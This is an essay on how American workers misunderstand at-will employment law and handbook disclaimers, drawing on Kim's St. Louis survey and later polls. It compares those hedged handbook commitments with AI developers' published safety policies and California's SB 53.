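# How Workers Read At-Will Disclaimers, and What This Says About Relying on AI Safety Commitments

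## At-will employment, handbook disclaimers and AI safety policies

At-will employment can be ended by either side at any time, for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, or for none. Most Americans who work in non-union private firms are employed at will. Many of their employers include a disclaimer in the staff handbook, stating that the handbook is not a contract or that the employer keeps the power to dismiss. Yet surveys, above all the one in Pauline Kim's *Bargaining with Imperfect Information* (1997), have found that most of the workers questioned believe the law protects them from unfair dismissal.

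Companies that build advanced AI systems now publish safety policies with a similar mixture of commitments and reservations. These policies describe how a developer will test for and limit severe risks from its models. Much of the language is hedged, meaning that a commitment is weakened by wording such as "may" or "we aim to", a condition, or a right to revise. A disclaimer is the strongest kind of hedge. Members of the public, investors and policymakers have to decide how far to rely on these policies. The research on workers is relevant to that decision because it is evidence of what people believe when the author of a commitment has kept the power to depart from it. However, that research concerns jobs, and how far it applies to AI needs a separate argument.

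### The at-will rule and its exceptions

Lawyers still quote an 1884 Tennessee judgment that an employer may dismiss workers "for good cause, for no cause or even for cause morally wrong". Kim explains that this rule is a default, which applies when an employment contract doesn't say how long the job will last. The two sides are free to agree on something else, but few do. Unions usually obtain protection against dismissal without cause, and constitutional and civil-service rules cover many government employees. According to NCSL, the association of American state legislatures, companies typically negotiate individual contracts only with senior staff. Nearly everyone else works at will. The National Law Review lists at-will employment as the default in every state except Montana.

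The exceptions forbid dismissal for particular reasons. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits dismissal because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and other federal statutes cover age and retaliation for union activity. Courts have added a public-policy exception, which covers dismissals that would punish a worker for obeying the law or using a legal right. Charles Muhl's *The employment-at-will doctrine* (2001) traces this exception to a 1959 California case. The Teamsters union had told Peter Petermann, one of its business agents, to lie to a state legislative committee. He told the truth, and the union fired him the next day. The court reasoned that letting an employer dismiss a man for refusing to commit perjury would weaken the state's law against perjury.

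By October 2000, on Muhl's count, 43 states recognized some form of this exception, but they disagreed about how broad it should be. Illinois extended it to an employee who had given the police information about a coworker's possible crimes, although no statute required him to. Wisconsin applied it only to policies already present in law. Missouri's exception is also narrow. As Kim describes it, a worker must point to a statute, a constitutional provision or a regulation based on a statute. For example, in a case that reached the state's supreme court in 2010, the employee relied on a statute making it a crime to dismiss someone for telling state officials about improper overtime pay, according to the employment law firm Littler (2010). She had won $30,000 in actual damages and $95,000 in punitive damages at trial.

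Eleven states also recognize a duty of good faith in employment, but their courts differ on whether it requires employers to have a reason for dismissal or only forbids malicious dismissals. These exceptions don't give workers general protection. Kim calls them numerous but narrow, and often hard to prove.

Under a just-cause rule, an employer may dismiss a worker only for a good reason, such as poor work or lack of work, whereas the at-will rule permits any reason the law does not forbid. Montana adopted a just-cause rule by statute in 1987. The Montana Code Annotated, in *39-2-903. Definitions* (2023), defines "good cause" as reasonable job-related grounds: failure to do the job satisfactorily, disruption of the business, material or repeated breach of the employer's written policies, or another legitimate business reason. The Montana Supreme Court (2005) has described a legitimate business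 reason as one that is not false, whimsical, arbitrary or capricious and that has some logical relation to the needs of the business.

Suppose a supervisor dismisses a warehouse packer after five years of good work because he dislikes her, for reasons that have nothing to do with discrimination. The dismissal is lawful in Missouri but unlawful in Montana, because personal dislike is not a job-related ground and she has finished her probationary period. Dismissing her because orders had dried up would be lawful in both states, and dismissing her because of her religion would be unlawful in both. At-will employment and just cause therefore differ on the many dismissals that are unfair but neither discriminatory nor retaliatory, and workers' beliefs differ from the law on these same dismissals.

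The gap matters because a well-known defense of the at-will rule assumes it doesn't exist. Richard Epstein, a law professor, argued in 1984 that employers and workers would not routinely enter at-will contracts that left them worse off, so the prevalence of these contracts suggests that they suit both sides. Kim replies that this inference holds only if enough workers know the terms. A worker who wrongly thinks the law already protects her has no reason to ask for job security or accept lower pay in exchange for it, so her failure to bargain is poor evidence of what she wants.

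### How handbook promises became enforceable, and how employers answered

Employers write handbooks to explain pay, conduct and discipline. For most of the twentieth century, courts treated their contents as something the employer gave voluntarily and could withdraw, but that changed in the 1980s. In the leading case, which Muhl describes, Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan had told a new manager, Charles Toussaint, that he would stay employed as long as he did his job. It had also given him a personnel manual of some 260 pages, which limited dismissal to "just cause". Michigan's supreme court held in 1980 that such statements could bind the company. The result is an implied contract, a binding agreement that a court infers from statements and conduct rather than from a negotiated contract. By October 2000, 38 states recognized implied contracts of employment.

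In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc.* (1985), the Supreme Court of New Jersey applied ordinary contract law. The employer's manual could count as an offer, and employees both accepted it and gave something in return by continuing to work when they were free to quit. The Michigan court put more weight on what the employer gains. In its view, a company that announces fair policies secures a loyal and cooperative workforce, and in return owes employees the treatment it announced. Neither court required employees to have negotiated anything.

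The New Jersey judges also explained that an employer could avoid this result simply by including, "in a very prominent position", a statement that the manual contains no promise of any kind and that the employer keeps the absolute power to dismiss anyone with or without good cause. Employers took the advice. Stephen Befort's *Employee Handbooks and Policy Statements* (2017) reports that American employers almost universally attach a disclaimer to their handbooks, and that in most courts a clear and conspicuous one defeats the employee's claim. Most states also let an employer revise or revoke a handbook promise without employees' consent, provided it gives reasonable notice. Befort criticizes this outcome, describing handbooks as having gone from gratuities to contracts and back again. Employers could keep the reassuring passages in their handbooks, since a disclaimer removes their legal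 force.

Some states never enforced handbooks. Befort names Georgia, Florida and Missouri, and Missouri matters most here because Kim ran her main survey in St. Louis. In *Johnson v. McDonnell Douglas Corp.* (1988), an employer had dismissed a clerk for absence under a handbook of 42 rules, and the Supreme Court of Missouri declined to create a "handbook exception" to the at-will rule. The court held that publishing a handbook was a unilateral act, not an offer to the staff. Kim reads the Missouri decisions as leaving a worker only one dependable way out of at-will status, a clear agreement for a fixed term. This gives her survey questions definite right answers, but it also limits what a wrong answer proves, because a worker who is mistaken in St. Louis to think that a handbook promise protects her might well be right in Newark.

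The Missouri and New Jersey courts drew opposite conclusions from the employers' power to change their handbooks at any time. The Missouri court thought this power, together with the general wording of the rules, meant that no reasonable employee could take the handbook as an offer to alter at-will status. The New Jersey court thought the power might as easily suggest that the company considered the manual important and wanted to keep it current. It found it "almost inevitable" that an employee would regard such a manual as legally binding. Neither court had survey evidence about what employees actually believed.

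### What an AI safety policy has in common with a handbook

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the safety policies of twelve developers, which it describes as covering how companies identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Developers usually call these policies "frameworks". The study found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them.

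An AI developer, like an employer with a handbook, writes its safety policy without negotiating the terms with the people who may come to depend on it, and it may later rewrite them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists the intention to update the policy over time among the elements these policies share. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the safety policy of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, from September 2023 onward. The latest, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on July 8, 2026. Frequent revision need not indicate bad faith. Anthropic (2026) says that risk governance in such a fast-moving field should be "iterative", and a policy written for the models of 2023 would fit those of 2026 badly. Still, a reader who relies on today's version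 relies on a document the developer can replace, much as the employees in New Jersey and Missouri relied on their handbooks.

Epstein's dispute with Kim has a parallel in AI safety commitments. A citizen or legislator who believes a developer's commitment is already binding has little reason to press for a binding one.

AI safety policies differ from employee handbooks in ways that limit the comparison. An employee gives work in return for what the handbook offers, and the New Jersey court based its implied contract on that exchange. Someone who only reads an AI safety policy gives the developer nothing, so it is hard to see how they could enforce it the same way. Employees also see how their company treats people over time, while outsiders see little of how a developer runs its tests.

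Legislation, by contrast, can give a company's own written policy a legal force that the company did not choose. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, defined in terms of "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks (statute quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that developers must also comply with their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties if they do not. Similarly, under the Montana Code Annotated's *39-2-904. Elements of wrongful discharge* (2023), a dismissal is wrongful if the employer first materially violated its own written personnel policy and so denied the employee a fair chance to stay.

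### Four questions to keep apart

Arguments about whether people misunderstand a hedged commitment tend to run several things together. Four questions need separate answers:

1. What do the words of the document, hedges included, commit its author to?
2. What do readers take those words to mean?
3. What do readers believe the law adds to the words?
4. Is it reasonable for a reader to act on that belief?

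An employer might write in its handbook that it dismisses staff only for good reason, then add on the last page that nothing in the handbook is a contract and that all employment is at will. On the wording alone, the employer can still dismiss staff without good reason. A worker who skips the last page, or takes it for a formality, may misread the handbook as a promise of just cause. Another may understand the disclaimer but feel secure anyway, because he mistakenly believes the law forbids unfair dismissal whatever a handbook says. A larger and plainer disclaimer might correct the first worker's belief, but it would probably do much less for the second, whose mistake is about the law.

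Now suppose that each of them turns down another job because the present one seems safe. Their reliance on the employer's statement is reasonable if a sensible person in the same position would feel justified in acting on it. Relying on a false belief can be reasonable if the employer encouraged the belief or the truth was hard to discover. It also matters what the worker was counting on. The Supreme Court of New Jersey remarked that Hoffmann-La Roche had almost always honored its manual, even though it denied that the manual had any legal force. An employee therefore had good grounds to expect the company to follow its own procedures, whether or not a court would have enforced them.

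Readers of an AI safety policy can make the same mistakes. A developer might write that it will not release a model until certain safeguards are in place, but reserve the right to amend the policy. Some readers will overlook the reservation. Others will notice it but assume that a regulator would step in if the company abandoned the safeguards. Whether they are right depends on the place and the date. The duty in California to comply with a published framework began only in January 2026, and the developer can still revise that framework.

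## Surveys of what workers believe about dismissal law

Epstein's argument that at-will contracts suit both sides depends on workers knowing the rule. In 1984 he gave little attention to the possibility that they don't, observing that the phrase "at will" is only two words long and means what it says. Andrew Morriss, another defender of the rule, also doubted in 1996 that workers misunderstood it. He argued that employees could hardly be "systematically fooled" about the employer's legal responsibilities when the rule leaves the employer with none. Kim answered that a rule may be obvious to a law professor and still be unclear to a layperson, and that Morriss had misstated this one by ignoring its exceptions.

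Edward Rock and Michael Wachter, also writing in 1996, offered a different defense from Epstein's. They accepted that firms follow a strong informal norm against dismissing people without cause. They argued that employers and workers leave this norm out of their contracts because going to court is costly and each side can punish the other without it. Workers who shirk may lose their jobs, and firms that treat people unfairly damage morale and find it harder to hire. On this account, leaving the norm out of the contract is a decision to keep courts from enforcing it. But a worker who believes that courts already enforce the norm has made no such decision, so this defense also depends on what workers believe.

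### Inferring preferences from employers' documents

J. Hoult Verkerke, a law professor, tried to bring data to the dispute in 1995 with a telephone survey of employers in Virginia, California, Texas, Michigan and New York. He asked which documents they gave employees and what those documents said about dismissal. Of the employers who responded, 52% expressly contracted for at-will employment, 33% specified nothing, and 15% promised to dismiss workers only for just cause. Employment is at will by default when nothing is specified, so about 85% of these employers were hiring at will. Verkerke concluded that most employers and employees prefer this arrangement.

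Kim objects to how Verkerke classified the documents. If a handbook listed specific grounds for dismissal, Verkerke assumed that the employer meant the protection to be legally enforceable. But Virginia courts would enforce such a promise only if it was in writing and signed, and New York courts required specific language and proof that the employee had relied on the promise. California courts enforced even general promises. The true share of just-cause contracts was therefore probably below 15%.

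Correcting that figure would only make at-will employment look more common. Kim's more serious objection is to what Epstein infers from its prevalence. A count of employers' documents would be the same whether workers had knowingly accepted the at-will rule or had never heard of it.

Verkerke acknowledged that his data did not show what employees knew, and he proposed an indirect test. If ignorance stops workers from bargaining for job security, better-informed workers should obtain it more often, and just-cause promises should be more common in some industries and occupations than in others. He found no such variation. Kim replies that other obstacles could hold back even a well-informed worker. A worker who asks for protection against dismissal may look like someone who expects to need it. An employer that sets up a system of hearings for one employee will also probably extend it to all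 of them, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. If such obstacles exist, Verkerke would have found little variation even if some workers knew much more than others.

### Earlier surveys

Before Kim, researchers who questioned people about dismissal had mostly asked what the law should be. In 1983 Frank Forbes and Ida Jones telephoned people in Omaha, Nebraska, and asked whether it was ethical for an employer to dismiss someone without a good reason, and whether they would support a legal requirement of just cause. In 1989 Elletta Callahan mailed a questionnaire to people in and around Syracuse, New York. It described eight general situations and thirteen specific cases in which employees had lost their jobs after opposing illegal or unethical conduct at work, and asked whether the employee should win a lawsuit. Both studies found significant support for limits on dismissal, but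 this support doesn't show what respondents believed the law was, because they could think an employee should win even if they knew she would lose.

Forbes and Jones asked one question about existing law and reported that few respondents knew an employer could dismiss without cause. But they paraphrased the question as whether an employer may fire someone "without giving a reason", which could mean either that the employer doesn't have to explain itself or that it needs no reason at all. Kim thought Forbes and Jones had published too little about their method for anyone to judge the result.

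A third study, by Deborah Schmedemann and Judi McLean Parks in 1994, found people's perceptions of the law "fundamentally accurate", which seems to contradict Kim's conclusion. The respondents were 220 business students and 46 practicing lawyers, all of whom completed the survey during coursework on related topics. For the legal questions, they had to assume that the employer had fired the worker for poor performance. The questions were about procedure, such as whether the worker had a right to an explanation or to a review by a senior manager. Someone could answer all of these correctly and still believe that an employer needs a good reason to dismiss a worker.

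### Kim's survey in St. Louis

Kim ran her survey between August and October 1996 at the six offices in St. Louis City and County where people filed for unemployment insurance. At that time claimants had to file in person, and they often had to wait to see a counselor. Kim's team approached 398 of them in the waiting rooms, and 337 completed the written form, a response rate of nearly 85%.

She chose claimants because she thought that what employers have to provide should depend on the knowledge of people who are looking for work and comparing offers, and most employees are not looking at any given moment. Missouri required claimants to search actively for work and to have earned a minimum amount over roughly the previous fifteen months. Respondents therefore had some experience of employment and would soon be deciding whether to accept another job.

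The form described eight dismissals and asked whether each was lawful or unlawful. It never used the term "at will", because Kim was more interested in whether people knew when the law protected them than in whether they could name the rule. The instructions said that the dismissals did not involve a union, a formal agreement about the terms of employment, or discrimination by race, sex, national origin, religion, age or disability. They also told respondents to answer with what they believed a court would find, "NOT what you would like the result to be".

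| Reason for dismissal | Answered "lawful" | Answered "unlawful" | Missouri law | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's personal dislike | 8.0% | 89.0% | Lawful | 89.0% |
| Mistaken belief that the employee stole money | 10.4% | 87.2% | Lawful | 87.2% |
| Hiring someone to do the same job for less | 17.8% | 82.2% | Lawful | 82.2% |
| Employee told a supervisor about a coworker's theft | 20.8% | 79.2% | Lawful | 79.2% |
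| Lack of work | 78.6% | 18.7% | Lawful | 18.7% |
| Unsatisfactory performance | 92.0% | 7.7% | Lawful | 7.7% |
| Employee refused to take part in illegal billing | 10.4% | 87.2% | Unlawful | 10.4% |
| Employee reported fire violations to a government agency | 8.9% | 88.7% | Unlawful | 8.9% |

The percentages for some questions add up to less than 100 because a few people left them blank.

On average, respondents answered 51% of the eight questions correctly. They judged unlawful dismissals to be lawful only 9.6% of the time, but judged lawful dismissals to be unlawful 60.7% of the time. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have produced similar error rates for both. The 60.7% figure includes dismissals for poor performance and lack of work, which are good reasons even under a just-cause rule. Without those two, the error rate on lawful dismissals was 84.4%.

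Kim calls the remaining six questions diagnostic, because they concern dismissals without a good reason. Someone who believed that the law requires just cause would call all six unlawful. That answer is right for the illegal billing and the fire violations, which fall under Missouri's public-policy exception, and wrong for the other four. Exactly two correct answers was also the score of 206 respondents, or 63%. Another 22% got three right, and fewer than 10% got more than three. If everyone had guessed at random, about 23% would have scored two and about 34% would have scored more than three. Most respondents were apparently applying a consistent rule that dismissal requires just cause, which is the law in Montana but not in Missouri.

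The wording of the question about personal dislike probably raised the share of respondents who got it wrong, 89%, which is the figure writers usually quote from this survey. In Kim's vignette, someone accuses the employee of dishonesty, and the supervisor knows the accusation is false but dismisses him anyway because he dislikes him. That is worse conduct than dismissing someone for dislike alone. The vignette about the mistaken accusation of theft includes the detail that the employee can prove the mistake in court, which might lead a layperson to think a court would help him. The question about cheaper labor has no such complication. The employee's work was satisfactory and the company wanted to pay someone else less, and 82.2% of respondents still got it wrong.

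A further weakness is that respondents had no "unsure" option. Some of the 89% may have had only a vague impression that such a dismissal must be illegal. Still, if unsure respondents split evenly between the two answers, at most 16% of all respondents were guessing, since only 8% chose "lawful".

Kim also noticed that her survey had not explicitly said that every employer was private, so government workers might have answered based on their own stronger protections. When she removed them and everyone who had not named an industry, 88.9% of the remaining 243 respondents were still wrong about dismissal for personal dislike, and 81.5% were wrong about dismissal to hire cheaper labor.

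### Education and earnings

Respondents with more education and higher pay scored somewhat higher, and the differences were statistically significant. The scores below are for the six diagnostic questions.

| Group | Respondents | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 20 | 35.0% |
| High school diploma or equivalent | 125 | 37.5% |
| Associate or technical degree | 31 | 39.2% |
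| Some college, no degree | 103 | 40.8% |
| College degree | 25 | 44.0% |
| Some graduate school or a graduate degree | 18 | 50.0% |
| Last job paid under $15,000 a year | 131 | 37.0% |
| $15,000 to $24,999 | 79 | 41.4% |
| $25,000 to $49,999 | 66 | 42.2% |
| $50,000 and over | 14 | 44.0% |

Only 18 people had graduate education and only 14 were in the highest income group, and the two groups probably overlap, so these figures can't establish how much lawyers' clients or senior managers know. They do suggest that the misunderstanding extended well beyond poorly educated workers. A score of 50% means three correct answers out of six, and nearly everyone recognized the two unlawful dismissals, so even the graduate group must typically have recognized only about one of the four lawful ones.

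The sample also underrepresented college graduates, who made up 14.8% of respondents aged 25 or over but 25.3% of adults in St. Louis city and county. Kim accepts that her figures may therefore overstate how much the workforce as a whole misunderstands the law. The overstatement would be small if other college graduates resembled those in her sample, who scored only a few points above the average of 40%.

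### New York, California and the rest of the country

A mistake about Missouri law might be peculiar to Missouri. To find out, Kim collected further answers in New York and California, which she reported in *Norms, learning, and law* (1999). The three states differ considerably in the exceptions they make to the at-will rule, yet the patterns of answers were remarkably similar. Estlund (2002), in *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights, and Why Does It Matter?*, gives the figures. The share who thought it unlawful to dismiss someone out of personal dislike was 91.7% in Missouri, 88.1% in California and 90.6% in New York. For replacement by cheaper labor, the shares were 82.2%, 81.3% and 86.1%. (The Missouri figure for dislike was 89% in the first article, and the difference apparently arises because the later one leaves out people who gave no answer.)

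If workers learned their rights from their own state's law, Californians' beliefs should have differed from Missourians'. The small differences that appeared had no evident connection to the differences in law. The same belief may therefore be more accurate in one state than in another, even if the workers who hold it have learned nothing about either state's law.

The larger set of answers also let Kim test whether workers learn the law from experience. Epstein had suggested that a worker who makes a bad bargain probably won't make the same mistake twice. Verkerke had suggested that many workers will discover what protection the law gives because they or their friends have lost a job. Kim found that the accuracy of workers' answers was not statistically significantly affected by having been fired, past union representation, years in the workforce, or responsibility for hiring and firing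 others. These results can't exclude a small effect, but they don't support the learning argument. Kim attributes the errors to workers confusing norms of fairness with law.

Richard Freeman and Joel Rogers asked the question more directly in a nationwide study that Estlund cites, and 83% of respondents believed it was unlawful to fire an employee "for no reason". This is useful corroboration because the sample was national and the question didn't mention a false accusation or an unkind supervisor, which might have aroused sympathy.

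### Surveys since 2015

More recent surveys have covered related questions. In November 2019 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,212 American workers whether each of seven actions by a private business was legal under federal law. Hertel-Fernandez (2020), in *American Workers' Experiences with Power, Information, and Rights on the Job*, reports that respondents were right 47% of the time on average. Most correctly identified illegal acts. For example, 86% knew that a business may not fire a worker for being Black, and 70% that it may not discipline one for organizing a union. They did much worse on acts he classed as legal, and only 13% knew that a business could promote a worker for supporting a political candidate.

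As in Kim's result, most errors overstated workers' protection, but the comparison is imperfect. None of the seven questions was about dismissal without a reason, and answers of "not sure" counted as incorrect. For example, only 29% knew that an employer may pay a worker more for losing weight. In a separate poll with a similar question, 36% of adults thought this was illegal, so many of those who missed it were probably unsure rather than mistaken. But 69% in that poll thought the political promotion was illegal.

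Some of the items also had no settled answer. Hertel-Fernandez scored firing a worker for being gay as legal, though federal appeals courts disagreed and the Supreme Court was then considering the question. He warns against relying on any single item for this reason. The item still allowed a comparison between states like Kim's. At the time, 24 states prohibited private employers from firing people for their sexual orientation, and the proportion of respondents who thought such firings were illegal under federal law was identical in those states and the others.

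Scores again rose with education and income, but they never became high. Workers with family incomes under $30,000 got 38% of the items right, compared with 55% for those with incomes of $150,000 or more. Union members scored barely higher than other workers, 49% to 47%.

The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for just-cause laws, commissioned another YouGov survey in June 2022. Tung and Sonn (2022), in *Fired with No Reason, No Warning, No Severance*, report that two-thirds of the 1,849 people surveyed supported such laws, including 61% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats. Like Forbes and Jones four decades earlier, Tung and Sonn asked people what the law should be, not what they thought it was, so some supporters may have believed that a just-cause law already existed.

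### Unusual respondents, or wishful answers

Kim's St. Louis respondents included no one entering the labor market for the first time and no one moving directly from one job to another, which might have affected the results. First-time job seekers probably know less about the law than experienced workers, so leaving them out should, if anything, have made job seekers look better informed.

The effect of leaving out people who already had jobs is harder to assess. Losing a job might teach people the law, in which case claimants would know more than other workers. Or workers who know the law might protect themselves by choosing unionized jobs or employers with a good reputation, and so seldom claim unemployment benefits. Kim points out that this second possibility could apply only to people whose employers had fired them, because knowing the law doesn't help anyone avoid an economic layoff,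 which is lawful under either rule. More than 35% of those who answered said no employer had ever fired them, and official figures suggested that as many as 70% of claimants might have quit or been laid off. Her later finding that having been fired made no significant difference to accuracy weakens the case for both possibilities, as does the 83% that Freeman and Rogers found in their national sample.

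People applying for benefits may also have had reasons to distort their answers, or may have described the law as they wished it were. The cover sheet stated in bold capitals that nobody at the agency would see the responses, and the questionnaire told respondents twice to predict a court's decision. Kim concedes that these precautions may not have worked on everyone. But many respondents had presumably just lost a job for lack of work, and 78.6% still said that such a dismissal was lawful, so they weren't simply declaring every dismissal illegal.

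But this can't rule out that respondents answered according to what seemed fair, since anyone who did would probably have given the same eight answers as someone who sincerely believed in a just-cause rule. The only evidence that they didn't is that Kim told them to predict a court's decision and they had no obvious reason to disobey. That seems enough to conclude that most of them held the mistaken belief, but perhaps not to treat 82% or 89% as a precise measure of how many did.

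### Whether a few informed workers are enough

Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that a market can work well even when most buyers know little. They used the example of electric clothes dryers. If enough customers compare prices, and shops can't tell which ones do, each shop has to offer everyone a competitive price. They calculated that, under certain assumptions about costs and what customers would pay, it might be enough for a third of customers to compare. Applied to employment, the argument would be that even if the survey figures are right, a minority of workers who understand the at-will rule could force employers to offer the job security that workers in general want.

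Kim tried to estimate the size of that minority. She counted respondents as informed if they got more than half of the six diagnostic questions right. Fewer than 10% met this standard, which she considers very generous. She warns against taking the comparison with Schwartz and Wilde's one-third too literally, since nobody knows the corresponding threshold for jobs.

Her stronger reply is that their model fits job security poorly. A customer who visits several shops learns everything she needs, because the dryers are identical and only the price varies. A worker has to understand the legal rule and also find out how a particular company dismisses people. Among Kim's respondents, 51% said they had received a handbook or personnel manual before accepting their most recent job, and 43% said they had received a written description of the company's dismissal policy. Only 14.3% had heard about the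 policy from a friend, relative or other outsider, and 22.6% had no information from any source on her list. A worker who holds out for a better offer may also lose the one she has, which is a serious risk if she is unemployed.

Schwartz and Wilde's argument also assumes that buyers compete in one market, but there are many labor markets. A janitor who dropped out of high school gains nothing from the legal knowledge of an engineer with a doctorate, because no employer sets terms to attract both.

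The surveys do not show that workers would obtain just-cause contracts if they understood the law, since asking for one would still risk making them look like shirkers. Kim concludes that her results support, at most, making just cause the default and letting employers contract out of it. She does not claim to have shown that a mandatory just-cause rule would be more efficient.

### Whether workers have much reason to learn the rule

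Estreicher (2002), in *Human Behavior and the Economic Paradigm at Work*, questions whether workers are making a mistake that matters. He argues that employees have considerable job security in practice, except during periods of layoffs. Citing work by Mayer Freed and Daniel Polsby, he says that wrongful dismissals affect only a small percentage of the workforce in a given year, so it may be rational for workers to care little about insuring themselves against one.

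Over a working life, the risk looks larger. In Tung and Sonn's survey, 40% of workers said that an employer had fired them or let them go, and 69% of those said it had happened for no reason or an unfair one. That comes to more than a quarter of all workers. A separate 2019 poll of 3,598 workers, which Hertel-Fernandez also reports, gives almost the same result. In that poll, 27% said that employers had fired them for a bad reason or no reason "sometimes" or "frequently" over their careers. These are workers' own accounts, and many of the employers would no doubt describe the events differently. The figures are also compatible with a low annual rate, but a worker deciding whether to give up some pay for job security should care about the risk over the years she expects to stay.

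Even if the risk is small, Estreicher's argument does little to support Epstein's. It explains why workers might not bother to learn the default rule, but if learning it isn't worth a worker's time, her silence about it can't be evidence that she prefers it. Indifference to the law also wouldn't, by itself, lead workers to make the same mistake.

Estreicher makes a fairer point when he asks why employers' misunderstandings deserve less sympathy than workers'. Estlund describes a RAND Corporation study that put the direct cost of wrongful-dismissal claims at about $100 per termination and concluded that employers were limiting their hiring as though the cost were a hundred times greater. A later reanalysis suggested a much smaller effect, but Estlund thinks employers would still be overestimating the danger if RAND had overstated the effect tenfold. Kim also notes that some employers in Verkerke's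 survey did not know the law. But employers have a better chance than workers of correcting their mistakes, because they hire repeatedly and the larger ones can consult lawyers. Estlund adds that employers' fear of juries may be partly realistic, since jurors come from the same public that believes the law already forbids unfair dismissal.

Verkerke once suggested that employees might just as easily underestimate their legal protection as overestimate it. In *Legal ignorance and information-forcing rules* (2015), he discussed how to inform people who don't know the law, and argued that their ignorance persists even when the contract states its terms in full.

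## What workers conclude when they are shown a disclaimer

An earlier test gives some support to Verkerke's argument that ignorance of the law persists even when a contract states its terms in full. In Part III of the St. Louis survey, Kim gave the same 337 people a sentence from an employer's document and asked whether a dismissal was lawful in light of it. One of the sentences was an at-will disclaimer. Part I had shown what workers believe when they know nothing about the employer's terms, while the disclaimer question shows what they believe just after reading, in plain words, that the employer can dismiss them without cause.

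### One dismissal, four statements

In all four questions, the company dismisses a satisfactory employee to hire someone who will do the same job for less. Kim kept this reason constant so that only the employer's statement would vary. In the first question, the personnel manual says the company may dismiss people "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause". In the second, the company sends the employee a letter offering "permanent employment". In the third, the manual says anyone who completes a 90-day probationary period becomes a permanent employee. In the fourth, the manual says the company will dismiss people "for just and sufficient cause only".

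All four dismissals were lawful in Missouri, whose courts left workers very few grounds to argue otherwise. Kim cites a 1988 appeals decision rejecting a claim by an employee who had relied on a promise of at-will employment, although Minnesota had allowed such a claim in 1981. In 1991 another Missouri appeals court held that even a written contract with an express just-cause clause did not overcome the at-will presumption.

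The table gives the share of respondents who called each dismissal unlawful. The last two columns split respondents by their answer in Part I, where the employer had made no statement.

| Employer's statement | All 337 | The 277 who had answered "unlawful" in Part I | The 60 who had answered "lawful" in Part I |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Part I) | 82.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Right to discharge "with or without cause" | 62.6% | 74.0% | 10.0% |
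| Letter offering permanent employment | 84.9% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| Permanent after probation | 82.5% | 90.6% | 45.0% |
| Dismissal for just cause only | 81.9% | 87.0% | 58.0% |

The three reassuring statements make almost no difference in the first column, but 277 people already thought the dismissal was unlawful when the employer had said nothing, so a promise of job security could not make them more likely to say so. Kim had designed this part of the survey to find out whether workers think such statements create legal protection. She realized that she couldn't learn this from the overall percentages, so she looked separately at the 60 people who had started with the correct answer. An offer of permanent employment led 27 of them to call the dismissal unlawful, and a promise of just cause led 35 to do so.

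Kim counts these answers as errors, which they were in Missouri. In Michigan, where the courts had enforced Charles Toussaint's personnel manual, a worker who thought a just-cause promise was binding could well have been right. The answer to the disclaimer question varies less by state, because most courts that enforce handbook promises also honor a clear and conspicuous disclaimer.

### Working through the disclaimer figures

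The percentages are easier to follow as numbers of people.

| Answer in Part I, with no statement | "Lawful" after the disclaimer | "Unlawful" after the disclaimer | No answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlawful" | 68 | 205 | 4 | 277 |
| "Lawful" | 54 | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| All respondents | 122 | 211 | 4 | 337 |

Of the 277 workers who had called the dismissal unlawful, 205 (74%) still did, 68 (24.6%) switched to "lawful", and four left the question blank. Of the 60 who had called it lawful, six (10%) switched to "unlawful". In total, 211 of the 337 workers (62.6%) now wrongly called the dismissal unlawful, down from 82.2%.

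Kim emphasizes that for nearly three-quarters of the people who already believed the law limits dismissal, a strong disclaimer "had no effect on their prior beliefs". She calls this troubling and infers that a simple disclaimer will not inform workers of their legal status, especially when it contradicts what they already believe.

The one-sentence disclaimer changed the answers of about a quarter of the people who had been wrong. Sixty-eight people moved toward the correct answer and six moved away from it, a split much too lopsided to be chance. The disclaimer changed the overall result far more than any of the promises did, though the promises had less room to change it.

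However, some of the 68 would probably have changed their answer anyway. When the company offered permanent employment, 14 of the 277 switched from "unlawful" to "lawful", and when it promised to dismiss only for just cause, 30 did. A promise of job security gives workers little reason to decide that a dismissal is lawful. Some of the 30 may have thought that saving money is a just cause, but others were presumably guessing or had misread the question. Kim noticed similar noise in Part I, where 7.7% said it was unlawful to dismiss someone for unsatisfactory work. If between 5% and 11% of the 277 would have switched whatever the statement said, the disclaimer changed the answers of roughly 14% to 20% of them.

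Kim's practical conclusion holds on either reading, because most respondents were still wrong after seeing the disclaimer. But a question with two possible answers can't show that the disclaimer had "no effect". A worker who went from being certain that the dismissal was unlawful to thinking it only slightly more likely than not would have given the same answer both times. That worker might behave differently from one who was still certain, for instance by asking about job security before accepting an offer.

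### A difficulty for Kim's own proposal

The result matters for the reform Kim favors. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that the law should sometimes choose a default rule that the better-informed side dislikes, so that this side has to reveal what it knows to get a different term. Kim applies this idea, known as a penalty default, to dismissal. Under the at-will rule, an employer who knows the law gains by keeping quiet, because its workers already think they have protection and won't ask for higher pay to make up for lacking it. If the default were just cause, an employer who wanted the freedom to dismiss at will would have to say so and bargain for it.

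But many employers would presumably say so in a sentence much like the one in her survey. If most workers who think they have just-cause protection still think so after reading that sentence, the new default would leave them nearly as misinformed as before. It could even leave them worse off in one respect, since a court could cite the clause as evidence that they had agreed.

Kim acknowledges the problem and suggests that courts could require clear and unambiguous evidence that both sides had agreed to at-will employment. An employer would then have to explain what just cause means and what the worker loses by giving it up. She concedes that the harder a default is to contract out of, the more it resembles the mandatory rule that she stops short of defending.

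### Limits of the comparison

The fall from 82.2% to 62.6% compares two answers from the same people, and Kim had no control group. A control group would have answered the question about cheaper labor a second time without seeing any employer's statement, which would have shown how many people change their answer when nothing relevant has changed. The number who changed their answer in response to the promises is only a rough substitute.

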